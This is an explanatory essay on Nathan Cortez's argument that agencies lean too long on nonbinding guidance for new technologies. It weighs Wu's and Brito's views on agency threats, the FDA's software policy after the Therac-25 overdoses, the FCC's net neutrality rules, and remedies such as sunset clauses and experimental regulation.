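# Nathan Cortez's "Regulating Disruptive Innovation" and how agencies respond to new technology

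## The debate over agency threats before 2014

Government agencies often face new technologies that their rules were not written for. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Nathan Cortez (2014), a law professor at Southern Methodist University, argued that these agencies can rely too long on nonbinding guidance and warnings. He argued that a tentative first response tends to become a weak permanent one, which usually changes only after a tragedy or some other large failure. His main evidence is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) handling of medical software from 1987 onward.

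Cortez was answering an essay by Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had defended agency threats three years earlier. Jerry Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), attacked Wu's essay for quite different reasons. Their disagreement only makes sense to a reader who knows the ordinary tools of an American agency.

### What an agency can do about a new product

An agency can respond to a new product by doing nothing, which takes no procedure, binds nobody and leaves every other option open. The product stays subject to whatever general law already applies to it. An agency can also announce that it will not enforce some requirement against products it could regulate, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. Courts seldom second-guess that choice. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court presumed that judges may not review an agency's refusal to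 enforce.

An agency can publish a guidance document, which states how it currently reads the law or plans to use its powers. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act, exempts such statements from the public-comment procedure required for binding rules, so an agency can issue and replace them quickly. Guidance does not legally bind firms, but they tend to follow it because the agency that wrote it also decides whom to investigate. DeMuth (2019), in *Can the Administrative State Be Tamed?*, counts guidance among the measures that lack the authority of formal rules but still affect private conduct. Universities have been subject to such guidance for years. According to *Regulation by Deal Comes to Higher Ed* (2025), the Department of Education traditionally carried out the civil rights statutes through rules made after public comment. Under President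 Obama, the executive branch began to rely more on informal policy letters, and by 2025 the government was negotiating terms with one university at a time, beginning with Columbia.

Rulemaking is the slow way to regulate. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Lawyers call this "informal" rulemaking because the 1946 Act also provides for a version with a trial-like hearing. Agencies almost never hold such hearings today, according to the Mercatus Center's *Rethinking Formal Rulemaking*. Even without a hearing, drafting can take years, the White House reviews many of the more important rules, and firms can ask a court to strike down the result. A rule that survives binds both the agency and every firm it covers. To change it, the agency normally has to repeat the whole procedure.

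The agency's remaining option is to bring a case against a particular firm under existing law. Unless the firm settles, the case ends in an adjudication, a formal decision that applies the law to that firm. The firm gets notice of the charges and a chance to defend itself, and it can appeal to a court. The order binds only that firm, though competitors will read it closely, and the agency can take a different position in a later case if it explains why. When a product is novel, there may be little existing law on the disputed issue, so the agency partly makes the law while it argues the case.

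### From disrupted firms to disrupted regulators

Cortez took the word "disruptive" from business theory, where Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School used it for a specific sequence of events. A newcomer starts with customers whom the established firms neglect, improves its product while keeping its early advantages, and moves upmarket until mainstream customers switch to it in volume. The established firms miss the newcomer because they focus on making good products better for their most profitable customers, which Christensen called sustaining innovation. The World Economic Forum (2016) illustrates the sequence with Netflix and the video-rental chain Blockbuster.

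People use the term far more loosely than this, and Christensen, McDonald and colleagues complain of widespread misunderstanding of the theory's core principles. Cortez also uses it fairly loosely. His abstract describes a disruptive innovation as one that can undermine existing products, firms or whole industries, with the Kodak camera, the Bell telephone and the Ford Model T as the classic cases. Little in his argument depends on the stricter version, because he is interested in the effect on the regulator. He uses the term "regulatory disruption" for cases where a new product, technology or business practice falls within an agency's jurisdiction but fits its existing rules badly.

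Delivery drones, an example Cortez doesn't use, show how an agency can have clear authority over a new technology but procedures too slow for it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authority over aircraft, but it wrote its rules for those with a pilot on board, so Amazon needed an exemption to test its drones outdoors. By the time the FAA granted it, as Democracy Journal's *Fewer Faster Smarter* recounts, the approved models were obsolete and Amazon was testing newer ones abroad.

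The analogy between firms and regulators is imperfect in a way that probably supports Cortez's argument. A disrupted firm loses customers and eventually closes, but an agency has no competitor, so it can keep a badly fitting policy for years without being forced to notice the problem.

### Wu's defense of threats

In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) disagreed with most legal scholars, who regarded threats as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process or as a way around it. He quotes one of them, Lars Noah, calling the use of threats an "intractable problem". Wu was already known for coining the term "net neutrality", the principle that Internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and one of his main examples comes from that field.

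In the passages that Brito quotes, Wu counts warning letters, official speeches, interpretations and private meetings as agency threats only where they give some warning of agency action over what a firm is doing or plans to do. He expressly excludes "mere policy guidelines, studies, reports, and similar materials". This matters for the later argument because Cortez describes Wu's threats as packaged in guidance documents, among other things, and a guidance document that explains the agency's thinking without hinting at any action would fall outside Wu's definition. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, rejects Wu's exclusion, arguing that guidelines and reports can form part of a threatening pattern. That fairly describes how officials behave, but it makes the category much broader.

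Wu gives examples of both public and private threats. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told the broadband industry in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms" of its users. The private example is a set of letters from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to sellers of clothing sold as bamboo, which the agency suspected was really rayon. Wu presented the letters as having led to formal action against manufacturers. Brito checked the dates and found that the FTC had acted against four manufacturers in August 2009 and wrote to 78 retailers only the following January. The error does little damage to Wu's theory, but it affects one of his two main examples.

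Wu thought scholars kept asking whether agencies could enforce informal statements and had neglected the question of when agencies should use them. He starts his argument from that question, assuming that agencies cannot enforce the statements.

Wu's answer depends on the state of the industry. When an industry is stable, its business models have settled and the relevant facts are fairly clear. But when it is changing fast, an agency cannot know what the product will become or how people will use it. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Wu argues that a specific rule based on guesses about the future is likely to be a bad rule. It is also likely to last, since rules are hard to undo, and litigation over it adds years of uncertainty. But if the agency waits, the industry fixes its norms and business models, and nobody represents the public during the period when that would be easiest.

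A threat is supposed to avoid both problems, because the agency can issue it quickly, adjust it as facts come in, and usually withdraw it if it proves mistaken or unnecessary. Wu adds that a warning letter can stop a doubtful practice before the agency has the facts for an enforcement decision, and that firms may prefer an informal process to being paralyzed by formal proceedings. A firm that disagrees can refuse to comply. The agency must then take formal action or drop the matter, which Wu regards as an important check on its power.

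Wu defends threats only in periods of "high uncertainty", such as when a technology or business model is new, and writes that informal methods are much harder to justify in mature, settled industries. So he does not recommend threats as a standing policy. This condition puts him much closer to Cortez than the titles of their articles suggest. Cortez accepts threats as a short-term step towards binding action, and Wu's argument for them no longer applies once the facts are known. Cortez's abstract summarizes Wu's advice on disruptive innovations without mentioning the condition.

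They still differ over what happens in between. Wu's condition describes when a threat is justified but not how to end one. Somebody at the agency has to notice that the industry has settled and then start the burdensome procedure that the threat was meant to postpone. This is particularly difficult with software because parts of it may never settle in Wu's sense, and an agency could cite uncertainty in good faith for decades.

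### Brito's objection

Brito, then a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, called Wu's thesis wrong and dangerous. He denies that an uncertain agency must choose between making law, ignoring the problem and issuing threats, because it can also investigate. Agencies routinely hold workshops, run staff inquiries and publish notices asking for information, and they can open a rulemaking and later abandon it. The Administrative Procedure Act even allows expedited rules in an emergency. The FCC published a formal inquiry into Powell's principles three years after the speech, and Brito sees no reason why it could not have begun with one. His point about fact-finding is sound, but it only partly answers Wu's concern, because an inquiry does not restrain conduct while it is under way.

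Brito makes a stronger argument when he uses Hayek against Wu. He argues that if officials know too little about an industry to write a sensible rule for it, they also know too little to tell its firms how to behave. Wu can reply that a mistaken threat does less harm than a mistaken rule. Brito answers that agencies will make more mistakes if each one does less harm, so the total harm may not fall. He adds that a threat would be pointless if firms could safely ignore it.

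Threats are also harder to challenge in court, because a warning letter, unlike a final rule or order, generally does not count as a final decision. Drawing on Noah's work, Brito describes how the FDA sends a letter alleging a violation, sometimes advises government purchasers to avoid the firm until it complies, and argues, if the firm sues, that the dispute is not yet ready for a judge. The problem is worse when the pressure is private. Álvarez Ugarte sorted 92 events from 2021 that a federal district court had described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a suit over official pressure on social media companies, and found that 67 were emails, calls or meetings. The court chose the events, so the proportion is only suggestive, but most of the events came to light because a lawsuit forced disclosure. By contrast, anyone can read and criticize published guidance.

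Brito's argument rests on an idea of the rule of law that he also takes from Hayek, that government should act under rules fixed and announced beforehand so that people can foresee how officials will use their power and plan accordingly. In his view, threats replace such rules with the wishes of whoever holds office. Wu had ended his essay with a joke about Don Corleone, the mafia boss of *The Godfather*, who got by without notice-and-comment procedures. Brito takes the joke seriously and compares Powell's speech to a protection racket.

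His case study is Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnetic balls that a Brooklyn company, Maxfield & Oberton, began selling as a desk toy in 2009. Some children swallowed the magnets and needed surgery. The company changed its labels, recalled older sets and stopped selling through about 600 retailers, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) concluded that warnings did not work. Banning the product would have required a rulemaking. Instead, in July 2012, the agency sent letters asking the makers of such toys to stop selling them and recall those already sold, and eleven agreed. Maxfield & Oberton refused, so CPSC staff contacted its retailers, and several, including Amazon and Urban Outfitters, dropped the product. The agency filed a formal complaint, also in July, the morning after the company submitted its own plan for corrective action. By December the company had shut down,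 before anyone had ruled on the complaint.

Brito admits that this is one anecdote, and it fits Wu's theory less well than he suggests. By July 2012 the CPSC had been dealing with the company for over two years, and a mandatory standard already kept such magnets out of toys for children under 14, so the facts were probably no longer as unclear as Wu requires. But the episode does show a gap in Wu's main safeguard. Maxfield & Oberton refused to comply and the agency turned to formal action, as Wu said it must, but this didn't help the company because the pressure that mattered was on shops, which had no reason to fight.

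Wu anticipated some of this. He concedes that agencies abuse threats, defends threats only under uncertain conditions, and lists uses he considers presumptively abusive, including threats meant to get around explicit limits set by Congress. Brito objects that Wu names nobody to enforce the list, and this objection holds, because regulators would follow the list only voluntarily. Brito also argues that Powell's speech belongs on the list, since courts later found that the FCC lacked authority for rules of that kind. That is a little unfair, because lacking authority is not quite the same as facing an explicit limit.

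Neither Wu nor Brito had much evidence on whether threats are reversible, the point that most concerns Cortez. Wu asserts that an agency can usually retract a threat that has failed, but Brito notes that Wu cites no evidence for this. Brito expects the opposite because officials want to protect their reputations, but he offers this as an intuition and supports it with one example, the closure of a toy company.

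## How the FDA handled medical software and the FCC handled the Internet

*The Mobile Health Revolution?* (Cortez 2014), a companion article on health apps, traces the FDA's policy on medical software to a radiation machine that overdosed six patients in the mid-1980s.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. The machine needed roughly a hundred times more beam current for X-rays because a filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

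AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, the company relied mostly on software that one programmer had written over several years. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened next from lawsuits and regulators' files.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. Practiced at the task, she quickly corrected the entry and pressed return through the remaining fields. If an operator made a correction during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, the program moved the turntable to suit the new entry but kept the beam settings for the old one. The screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine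 fired again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal session, and the patient died five months after the treatment.

In April, an identical error occurred with another patient at the same clinic, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then practiced the keystrokes until they could produce the malfunction at will, which AECL's engineers had failed to do. The Therac-20 turned out to have the same bug. At the University of Chicago, students' erratic typing had been blowing the machine's fuses for as long as the center had owned it, but nobody was hurt because the hardware stopped the beam.

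Leveson and Turner count six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, from eleven installed machines. Three patients, one of whom already had terminal cancer, died of complications from the overdose. A fourth died of her cancer before she could have the hip replacement she needed because of the radiation. One of the two survivors lost a breast and the use of an arm. A different bug caused the last accident, so fixing the first bug would not have made the machine safe.

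The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, less than three weeks after AECL filed an accident report. It sent the company's correction plan back several times and in February 1987 had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use. The final plan, in July 1987, added independent hardware protection. Leveson and Turner call the agency's response impressive, given how little experience it had with such problems. The FDA had no software policy and relied on its formal powers over defective products.

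The FDA had done less well before the accidents. Its premarket review of the Therac-25 was light. Under a procedure known as 510(k), the manufacturer had to show that the machine was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The FDA accepted the comparison even though, as Cortez points out, no earlier radiation machine had depended so heavily on software. Hospitals also had no legal duty to report accidents until Congress changed the law in 1990.

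### A draft policy that lasted until 2005

In 1986 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, promised in a speech to regulate software as little as public health allowed. The agency published a draft policy along those lines on September 25, 1987, and an updated draft in November 1989. Cortez describes the policy as a direct result of the Therac-25 accidents. But he notes in a footnote that the FDA began work on it in 1985, before any patient had died of an overdose, so the accidents probably added urgency to work already under way.

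*FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* lists four kinds of software that the draft exempted from registration and premarket notification. Three are fairly uncontroversial: general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners make for their own practice, and programs for teaching or nonclinical research. The fourth covered any product that allowed for "competent human intervention" before it affected a patient's health. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the FDA's example, a system whose output a clinician can check and interpret using judgment and experience. Software that did not allow for such intervention needed premarket notification if it was equivalent to an existing product, and full premarket approval, which is much more demanding, if it was not.

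To illustrate the test, Cortez contrasts a program that tells a nurse to inject a dose immediately with one that recommends a dosing schedule well in advance. Only the second leaves time to think. He calls the distinction "neat but facile" because people tend to trust a computer even when they suspect it is wrong. The Tyler operator also had a chance to intervene, but she pressed the key to proceed. In applying the test, the FDA considered whether a competent person could catch an error and ignored how often that would happen.

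However, the exemption would not have covered the Therac-25, which fired its beam without a clinician checking the software's work and had already gone through premarket notification. So the draft relaxed the rules for software that advises clinicians after accidents involving software that controlled a machine.

The draft is also an odd example of an agency threat, because in its best-known part the FDA told firms what they did not have to do. Cortez says that the FDA's approach fits Wu's framework "strikingly well", and the part about products that still needed notification does contain a warning. But the history of the best-known part is better evidence about informal exemptions, which may well be harder to withdraw than threats because firms build products around them.

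The FDA noticed that the draft was becoming outdated. In the mid-1990s FDA staff planned to rewrite the draft around the risk to the patient, using criteria such as the seriousness of the disease, the time available to act on the information and the clarity of the algorithm. The agency then called a two-day workshop for September 1996 to clear up confusion about its requirements, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA to hold medical software hearing* (1996). It never finalized a replacement, and in January 2005 it withdrew the 1989 draft in an annual list of guidance documents, a little over seventeen years after the first version. Cortez rounds this up to eighteen years. Lawyers kept using the withdrawn draft to advise clients because they had nothing else.

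The FDA said in 2011 that software had become too varied for a single policy. Cortez finds it perverse that the agency offered less guidance as software became more important. The FDA's reason is more reasonable than he allows, since a pacemaker and a billing program have little in common, but it doesn't explain why the agency left an obsolete draft in place for so long.

The FDA had other policies on software besides the draft. Its reviewers had separate draft guidance from 1991 for programs inside medical devices, and the FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996) was meant to replace that guidance. Cortez himself mentions a binding 1996 rule on how manufacturers must design and test devices, including their software, and dozens of device categories written into the agency's regulations. He regards most of this as piecemeal and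 too flexible, which is fair, but his criticism that the FDA relied on nonbinding documents fits advisory software much better than software that runs a machine.

### Mobile health apps

The FDA tried again in July 2011, four years after the first iPhone, with draft guidance on mobile medical apps, which it finalized in September 2013. The agency said it would regulate an app that worked as an accessory to a medical device, such as a blood glucose monitor that plugs into a phone, or that turned the phone itself into a device. It would not regulate apps that fell outside the legal definition of a device, such as electronic textbooks and office software. It would use enforcement discretion for a large group in between, which arguably met the definition but seemed less risky. It also reassured phone manufacturers and app stores that it was interested only in app developers.

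The boundary was unclear for the most ambitious apps. Under the draft, the FDA would regulate an app that applied a formula to a patient's data to produce a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for clinical use, but it would only monitor apps that automated clinicians' common diagnostic and treatment tasks. Cortez could not say which category covered an app that tells parents whether to take a child to the emergency room. The FDA also "strongly recommends" that developers in the discretionary group follow its manufacturing rules, although it did not plan to enforce those rules against them.

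Cortez argues that the FDA was repeating its mistake of 1987 by responding to a new kind of software with a nonbinding document and postponing the hardest cases. In May 2013, the FDA sent its first letter to an app company, telling the maker of a urine-testing app that it needed clearance. The FDA titled it an "It Has Come To Our Attention Letter", a gentler form than its usual warning letter. By then the FTC had brought formal cases over two apps that claimed to treat acne with colored light from a phone screen, although it settled them for only $1,700 and $14,924.

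The parallel is only partial. The FDA finalized the app guidance in 26 months but never finalized the software policy. By March 2013 it had reviewed about 100 apps under ordinary device law, in about 110 days each. It also faced pressure to do less. Two senators had tried to block the final guidance until late 2013, and a House committee warned against overregulation during three days of hearings. Cortez concedes that the first generation of apps did not seem very dangerous, but he worries that medical software tends to become more important to patients' safety over time while the policy for it stays the same.

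The app guidance also fits poorly with Cortez's view that agencies usually regain interest only after a tragedy, because no disaster with apps preceded it. He could reply that the FDA issued only another nonbinding document, so it remains unclear whether the agency would have made a rule without a disaster.

### Whether the FDA's restraint did harm

Cortez cites a *New York Times* investigation of newer radiation machines to show that the old problems had returned. The newspaper found 621 mistakes in New York State between 2001 and 2008. In 284 cases, the radiation missed some or all of its target or hit the wrong part of the body. At one Manhattan hospital, software crashes erased the settings that should have shaped the beam, and a man with tongue cancer received fatal doses on three consecutive days. At a Brooklyn hospital, a woman with breast cancer received three and a half times her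 prescribed dose in each of 27 sessions, while the screen showed that a part called a wedge was missing.

These accidents are very similar to those of the 1980s, but they are weak evidence against the 1987 policy. The machines were medical devices regulated by the FDA, not exempt advisory programs. Many of the errors also had little to do with how software reached the market. In Brooklyn a therapist programmed the machine wrongly, and in 50 of the New York cases staff gave a patient radiation intended for someone else. The figures also leave out the number of treatments, so they cannot show whether radiation therapy had become more or less dangerous since 1987.

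Cortez also notes that in February 2010 the FDA disclosed voluntary reports of 260 malfunctions, 44 injuries and six deaths linked to health information technology, a field that includes electronic records and that the agency had mostly left alone. The true totals were surely higher, because hospitals rarely report such problems. But these counts don't show how many injuries and deaths stricter regulation would have prevented. Had the FDA regulated this software, much of it would probably have gone through the same 510(k) procedure that let the Therac-25 onto the market.

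The engineering failures behind the Therac-25 were not unique to medicine either. In 1993, Leveson and Turner observed that software was replacing hardware safety devices in commercial aircraft and nuclear power plants, two industries with strict regulators. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective three decades after the accidents, that engineers still place great confidence in software and that software often controls the hardware backups. Bad medical software certainly hurt patients during the years of the draft policy, but Cortez's figures do not show how much the FDA was to blame.

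### The FCC and net neutrality

Cortez contrasts the FDA with the FCC, which he says began with threats about the Internet and then turned them into binding rules and enforcement "shortly thereafter". He names no particular documents in his abstract, but the sequence fits the FCC's record. After Powell's 2004 speech on Internet freedoms, the FCC adopted a policy statement in 2005 declaring, among other principles, that consumers are entitled to access the lawful content and run the applications of their choice.

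At the same time, the FCC made those principles harder to enforce by classifying Internet access over telephone lines as an "information service". It can regulate information services far less than "common carriers", such as telephone companies, which must serve all customers alike. *Net Neutrality and Regulatory Analysis* (2007) warned that the FCC would need a rulemaking to create enforceable rules.

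The FCC tried enforcement first. In November 2007 two advocacy groups, Free Press and Public Knowledge, complained that Comcast was violating the policy statement. The FCC (2008) agreed that the company had interfered with customers' use of file-sharing programs such as BitTorrent. It ordered Comcast to stop by the end of the year and to disclose how it would manage its network afterwards. Robert McDowell, a Republican commissioner, objected in his dissent that the agency's formal complaint procedure applied only to common carriers, which Comcast was not (FCC, 2008).

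Comcast complied but sued and won. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had not tied its order to any power Congress had given it. The FCC's threat had therefore worked on the company even though its attempt at enforcement failed in court.

In December 2010 the FCC issued binding rules that prohibited blocking and unreasonable discrimination and required providers to disclose their network practices. According to the FCC's *Disclosure Requirements for the Open Internet*, the agency acted because some providers had blocked or degraded content without telling users, despite the 2005 principles. McDowell dissented again, arguing in a statement published by the FCC (2010) that nothing in the market was broken and that the agency still lacked authority. The rules came nearly seven years after Powell's speech, which is a long time to describe as "shortly", but the FCC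 still acted much faster than the FDA.

### Whether the comparison still works

The D.C. Circuit struck down all of the 2010 rules except the disclosure rule in *Verizon v. FCC* in January 2014, the year Cortez's article appeared. The court accepted that the FCC had some authority over broadband, but held that the bans on blocking and discrimination treated providers as common carriers, which the agency's own classification of broadband did not allow. The FCC responded in 2015 by reclassifying broadband as a common-carrier service, and the court upheld the new rules. The agency repealed them in 2017 under a Republican chairman and restored them in 2024 under a Democratic one. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposed the restoration, complained of "see-sawing" between imposition and repeal.

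For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which is how broadband could change legal category with each administration. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 with *Loper Bright*, which required judges to find the best reading themselves. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that standard, concluded that broadband is an information service and set aside the 2024 rules.

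Cortez praised the FCC for following up its threats, but most of the resulting rules did not last. The main exception is the disclosure requirement, since even the 2017 repeal kept a version of it. For most of this period, the FDA's informal approach gave firms a more stable policy than the FCC's binding rules did, although stability has little value if the policy is bad.

Cortez could reasonably reply that the FCC lost because of doubts about its authority, not because it moved from threats to rules at the wrong moment. The FDA had less of this problem because the legal definition of a medical device is very broad, so a software rule from the 1990s might well have survived in court. But this reply also weakens the contrast between the two agencies, because regulatory disruption in Cortez's sense assumes that the agency has jurisdiction, and the FCC's jurisdiction over broadband was in dispute.

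The cases differ in other ways that could explain the outcomes. The FCC dealt with a fairly small number of large providers and a few practices that it could describe in a page of principles. Organized advocacy groups also filed complaints with it. The FDA faced thousands of products with different uses and risks, and the patients they harmed often did not know that software was involved. Agencies in such different positions would probably have moved at different speeds whatever tools they began with.

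The FDA case shows that a tentative policy can outlast the conditions it was written for by many years, even when the agency's own staff want to replace it. This is a problem for Wu's assumption that informal measures are easy to adjust. But two cases cannot show how often policies persist like this. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large set of guidance documents from the start, including the ones that agencies promptly replaced and nobody wrote articles about.

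Inertia aside, *Loper Bright* may make the pattern more common. An agency that doubts its authority now takes a greater risk by issuing a binding rule, while most guidance is still hard for courts to review.

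## What Cortez proposed in 2014, and the alternatives

Cortez accepts agency threats as a first step, so readers can easily mistake him for someone who recommends guidance documents as a lasting way to regulate. He argues against that use of them. In his abstract, Cortez reasons roughly as follows:

1. An agency that answers a disruptive innovation mainly with threats can create a weak default.
2. Inertia protects this default, so the agency keeps it after the technology has changed.
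3. The inertia usually lasts until a tragedy or some other massive failure revives interest in regulation.
4. Until then, the public has worse regulation than the agency could have provided.

Cortez concludes that an agency should use threats only as a short step toward binding action, and that it need not be so tentative in the first place.

The FDA's software policy shows that a tentative posture can harden in this way. But binding rules suffer from inertia too, so this is a reason to prefer them only if agencies revise rules more readily than guidance, or if an outdated rule does less harm than outdated guidance. Agencies probably don't revise rules more readily, given the procedure involved. An outdated rule may still do less harm, since the agency can at least enforce it and firms can challenge it in court. Wu would answer that an outdated rule also binds everyone to the agency's mistake.

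### How the remedies would work

Cortez suggests that an agency worried about regulating too early or wrongly can adjust the timing or enforcement of its ordinary tools. He gives no specific designs in his abstract, but sunset clauses, deadlines and phased duties are natural examples.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the agency renews it, so the agency can issue a binding rule before it is sure of the facts. With phased duties, the agency starts with requirements that cost companies little and adds more expensive ones later. In 1987, for example, the FDA could have required makers of advisory software to register at once, report malfunctions from the second year, and submit riskier programs for premarket review from the fourth. The malfunction reports would have helped the FDA decide which programs were risky.

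A deadline is weaker, because an agency can miss it. Congress can strengthen a deadline with a statutory "hammer", a default rule that takes effect if the agency does not act in time. *Statutory Hammers* (2026), an essay in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, argues that hammers also discourage obstructive lawsuits, presumably because a firm that delays the agency's rule ends up under the default instead. Hammers are difficult to use for a new technology because Congress has to write the default in advance, when it probably knows even less than the agency.

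Alternative enforcement could mean, among many other things, that an agency makes a rule binding but spends the first two years ordering violators to fix problems and fines only those that refuse. Firms would get time to adapt, as they do under a threat, but would have a definite legal duty from the start. The risk is that the agency never ends the lenient period, which would be another form of the same inertia.

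Cortez is more specific about turning threats into law, and offers the FCC's handling of the Internet as a model. The agency warns firms about the practices that concern it, and soon afterwards makes a rule or brings a case. Someone still has to decide how long the agency can rely on warnings. One solution, which is not in Cortez's abstract, is that the agency could state in each warning the date by which it will either propose a rule or withdraw the warning.

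### If the 1987 draft had expired every three years

Suppose the FDA had announced in September 1987 that its draft software policy would expire every three years unless the agency renewed it. The FDA would have faced five renewal decisions, in 1990, 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2002, before it withdrew the draft in January 2005. If the three-year period had restarted with the November 1989 revision, the agency would still have faced five decisions, the last in 2004.

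The 1996 decision would probably have mattered most, because it would have fallen in the same month as the FDA's workshop on software, when staff already wanted to replace the draft. The draft had no expiry date, so the agency could listen to the complaints and then do nothing. An expiry date would have ended the exemption for advisory software unless the FDA acted, and the software's makers, facing ordinary device law, would have had a strong reason to press for a replacement. They might have pressed even harder for a simple renewal, though, which would have required only one short notice from the FDA.

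The expiry dates would not have helped the FDA decide what to write instead or given it more staff to write it. They also would not have protected anyone from a faulty radiation machine, which the exemption never covered. After the FDA actually withdrew the draft, it took more than six years to propose a policy even for mobile apps. Lawyers kept using the withdrawn draft in the meantime, so a lapsed policy can evidently survive as custom when nothing replaces it.

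### Whether temporary rules stay temporary

In the 1970s and 1980s, American states adopted many sunset clauses to get rid of obsolete rules, programs and agencies. Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, reports that most of these clauses led to repeated renewals, until the supposedly temporary measures became permanent. The inertia that Cortez describes thus persisted under a procedure meant to overcome it.

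Later evidence is a little more encouraging. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarizes a 2025 study of state legislation, reports that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Sunsets on whole agencies brought the most consistent gains. Sunsets on rules helped only where legislators exercised real oversight and the rule lapsed unless somebody acted to keep it. The three-year draft would have lapsed by default, but the threat may not have been credible, because few people would have believed that the FDA was ready to subject all that software to premarket notification at once.

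Ranchordás, a law professor at Tilburg, wants regulators to test new rules as well as give them an expiry date. In what she calls an experimental regulation, the regulator departs from existing law for a fixed period, applies the new rule to a limited group or area, and evaluates the results before deciding whether to extend it to everyone. In 2015, Portland, Oregon, let the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft operate in a pilot that required them, among other things, to serve disabled passengers. The city planned a four-month pilot but extended it, and proposals for permanent rules followed after about six months.

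The evaluation distinguishes this approach from the routine renewals of the 1970s, and courts can sometimes require one. In *Public Service Commission v. Federal Power Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit sent a gas-pricing experiment back to the agency, which had repeatedly extended the program without meaningfully reviewing how it had worked. A similar duty might have forced the FDA to check whether clinicians caught the errors that its exemption relied on them to catch.

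Medical software still fits Ranchordás's proposal awkwardly. She recommends experimental rules for fast-changing sectors that pose no great danger to health or safety as long as firms meet adequate requirements. A program that organizes a doctor's appointments fits that description much better than one that recommends doses. She also lists health care among the sectors that change slowly and can have longer trials, but medical software changes much faster than hospitals do.

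Temporary rules also make it hard for firms to plan. Ranchordás's example is a federal tax credit for renewable energy that came up for renewal every three years, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop. Investors had to commit money without knowing whether the credit would still exist when the turbines started running. A three-year rule would have been less of a problem for the maker of a small advisory program, but it could have deterred a firm planning long clinical studies.

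Each renewal also gives companies and patients another chance to lobby, and the companies will usually be better organized. Reviews take staff time too. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* warns that poor reviews can lead to disruptive changes that leave people worse off. These are good reasons not to put expiry dates on every rule, but they apply less strongly to policies that an agency itself describes as tentative, because there are fewer of those and the agency has already admitted it will need to revisit them.

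### What happens while an agency waits

Cortez attributes the problem to inertia, but Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, blames administrative law and politics. When nobody knows the effects of a technology, an agency cannot easily estimate a rule's costs and benefits or defend it against critics and lawsuits, so it postpones the rule. Meanwhile, the new firms grow, hire lobbyists and form a trade association, and the public gets used to the product. By the time the agency has evidence, the industry is strong enough to block the rule.

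If Wansley is right, a sunset clause addresses only part of the problem. An agency that reconsiders its policy every three years would face a stronger industry each time, and the first decision may be the only one it can win. The FDA's experience partly supports his theory, since members of Congress were pushing back by the time the agency finalized its app guidance. The theory explains less well why the FDA failed to finish a policy in the 1990s that its own staff wanted.

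Wansley would let an agency act before it has the facts. The agency would first have to show that a new technology plausibly creates a significant risk, meaning only that the feared harm is consistent with existing science. It would then design randomized experiments to test the technology and ways of making it safer. Where necessary, it would ban or limit use of the technology outside the experiments until they ended. Courts would check that the risk was plausible and that the restrictions were limited in time and scope. After the experiments, the agency would have to make a rule through the ordinary procedure or lift the restrictions.

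For advisory software, such an experiment could have tested the assumption behind the 1987 exemption. The FDA could have given some clinicians programs with known errors, in simulated cases, and counted how many errors they caught. This would have been cheap and harmless, and it would not have needed a moratorium. A moratorium on the software would have been much harder to justify, because hospitals were already using such programs. Developers also kept revising them, so the trial might have produced good evidence about a version that was no longer in use.

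One objection is that established firms would use moratoria to keep out competitors. Wansley replies that these firms often want the larger market for themselves, as when tobacco companies bought e-cigarette makers or started their own brands. This is plausible for cigarettes but less so for taxis, where the newcomer takes the established firm's customers. Wansley accepts that controlled trials are unsuitable for harms that take decades to appear, that they may be unethical for catastrophic risks, and that no experiment can settle a dispute about values.

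Wansley's account also raises a problem with Cortez's argument, which relies on a disaster to finally make the regulator act. Wansley worries that a well-publicized self-driving car crash could turn the public against a technology that would save lives overall. A regulator that waits for a disaster may therefore overreact when it comes, which is another reason to want a review that does not need a disaster to trigger it.

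### Rules that do not depend on the type of firm

An agency can choose the right moment to act and still write a rule that soon stops fitting. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, trace much of the misfit between old rules and new businesses to the rules' assumptions about how firms are organized. A fire inspector can easily arrange to visit a hotel with 500 rooms and full-time staff. Requiring the same inspection works badly for somebody who rents out a spare bedroom ten days a year and has a job during office hours, although guests in both places need a way out of the building.

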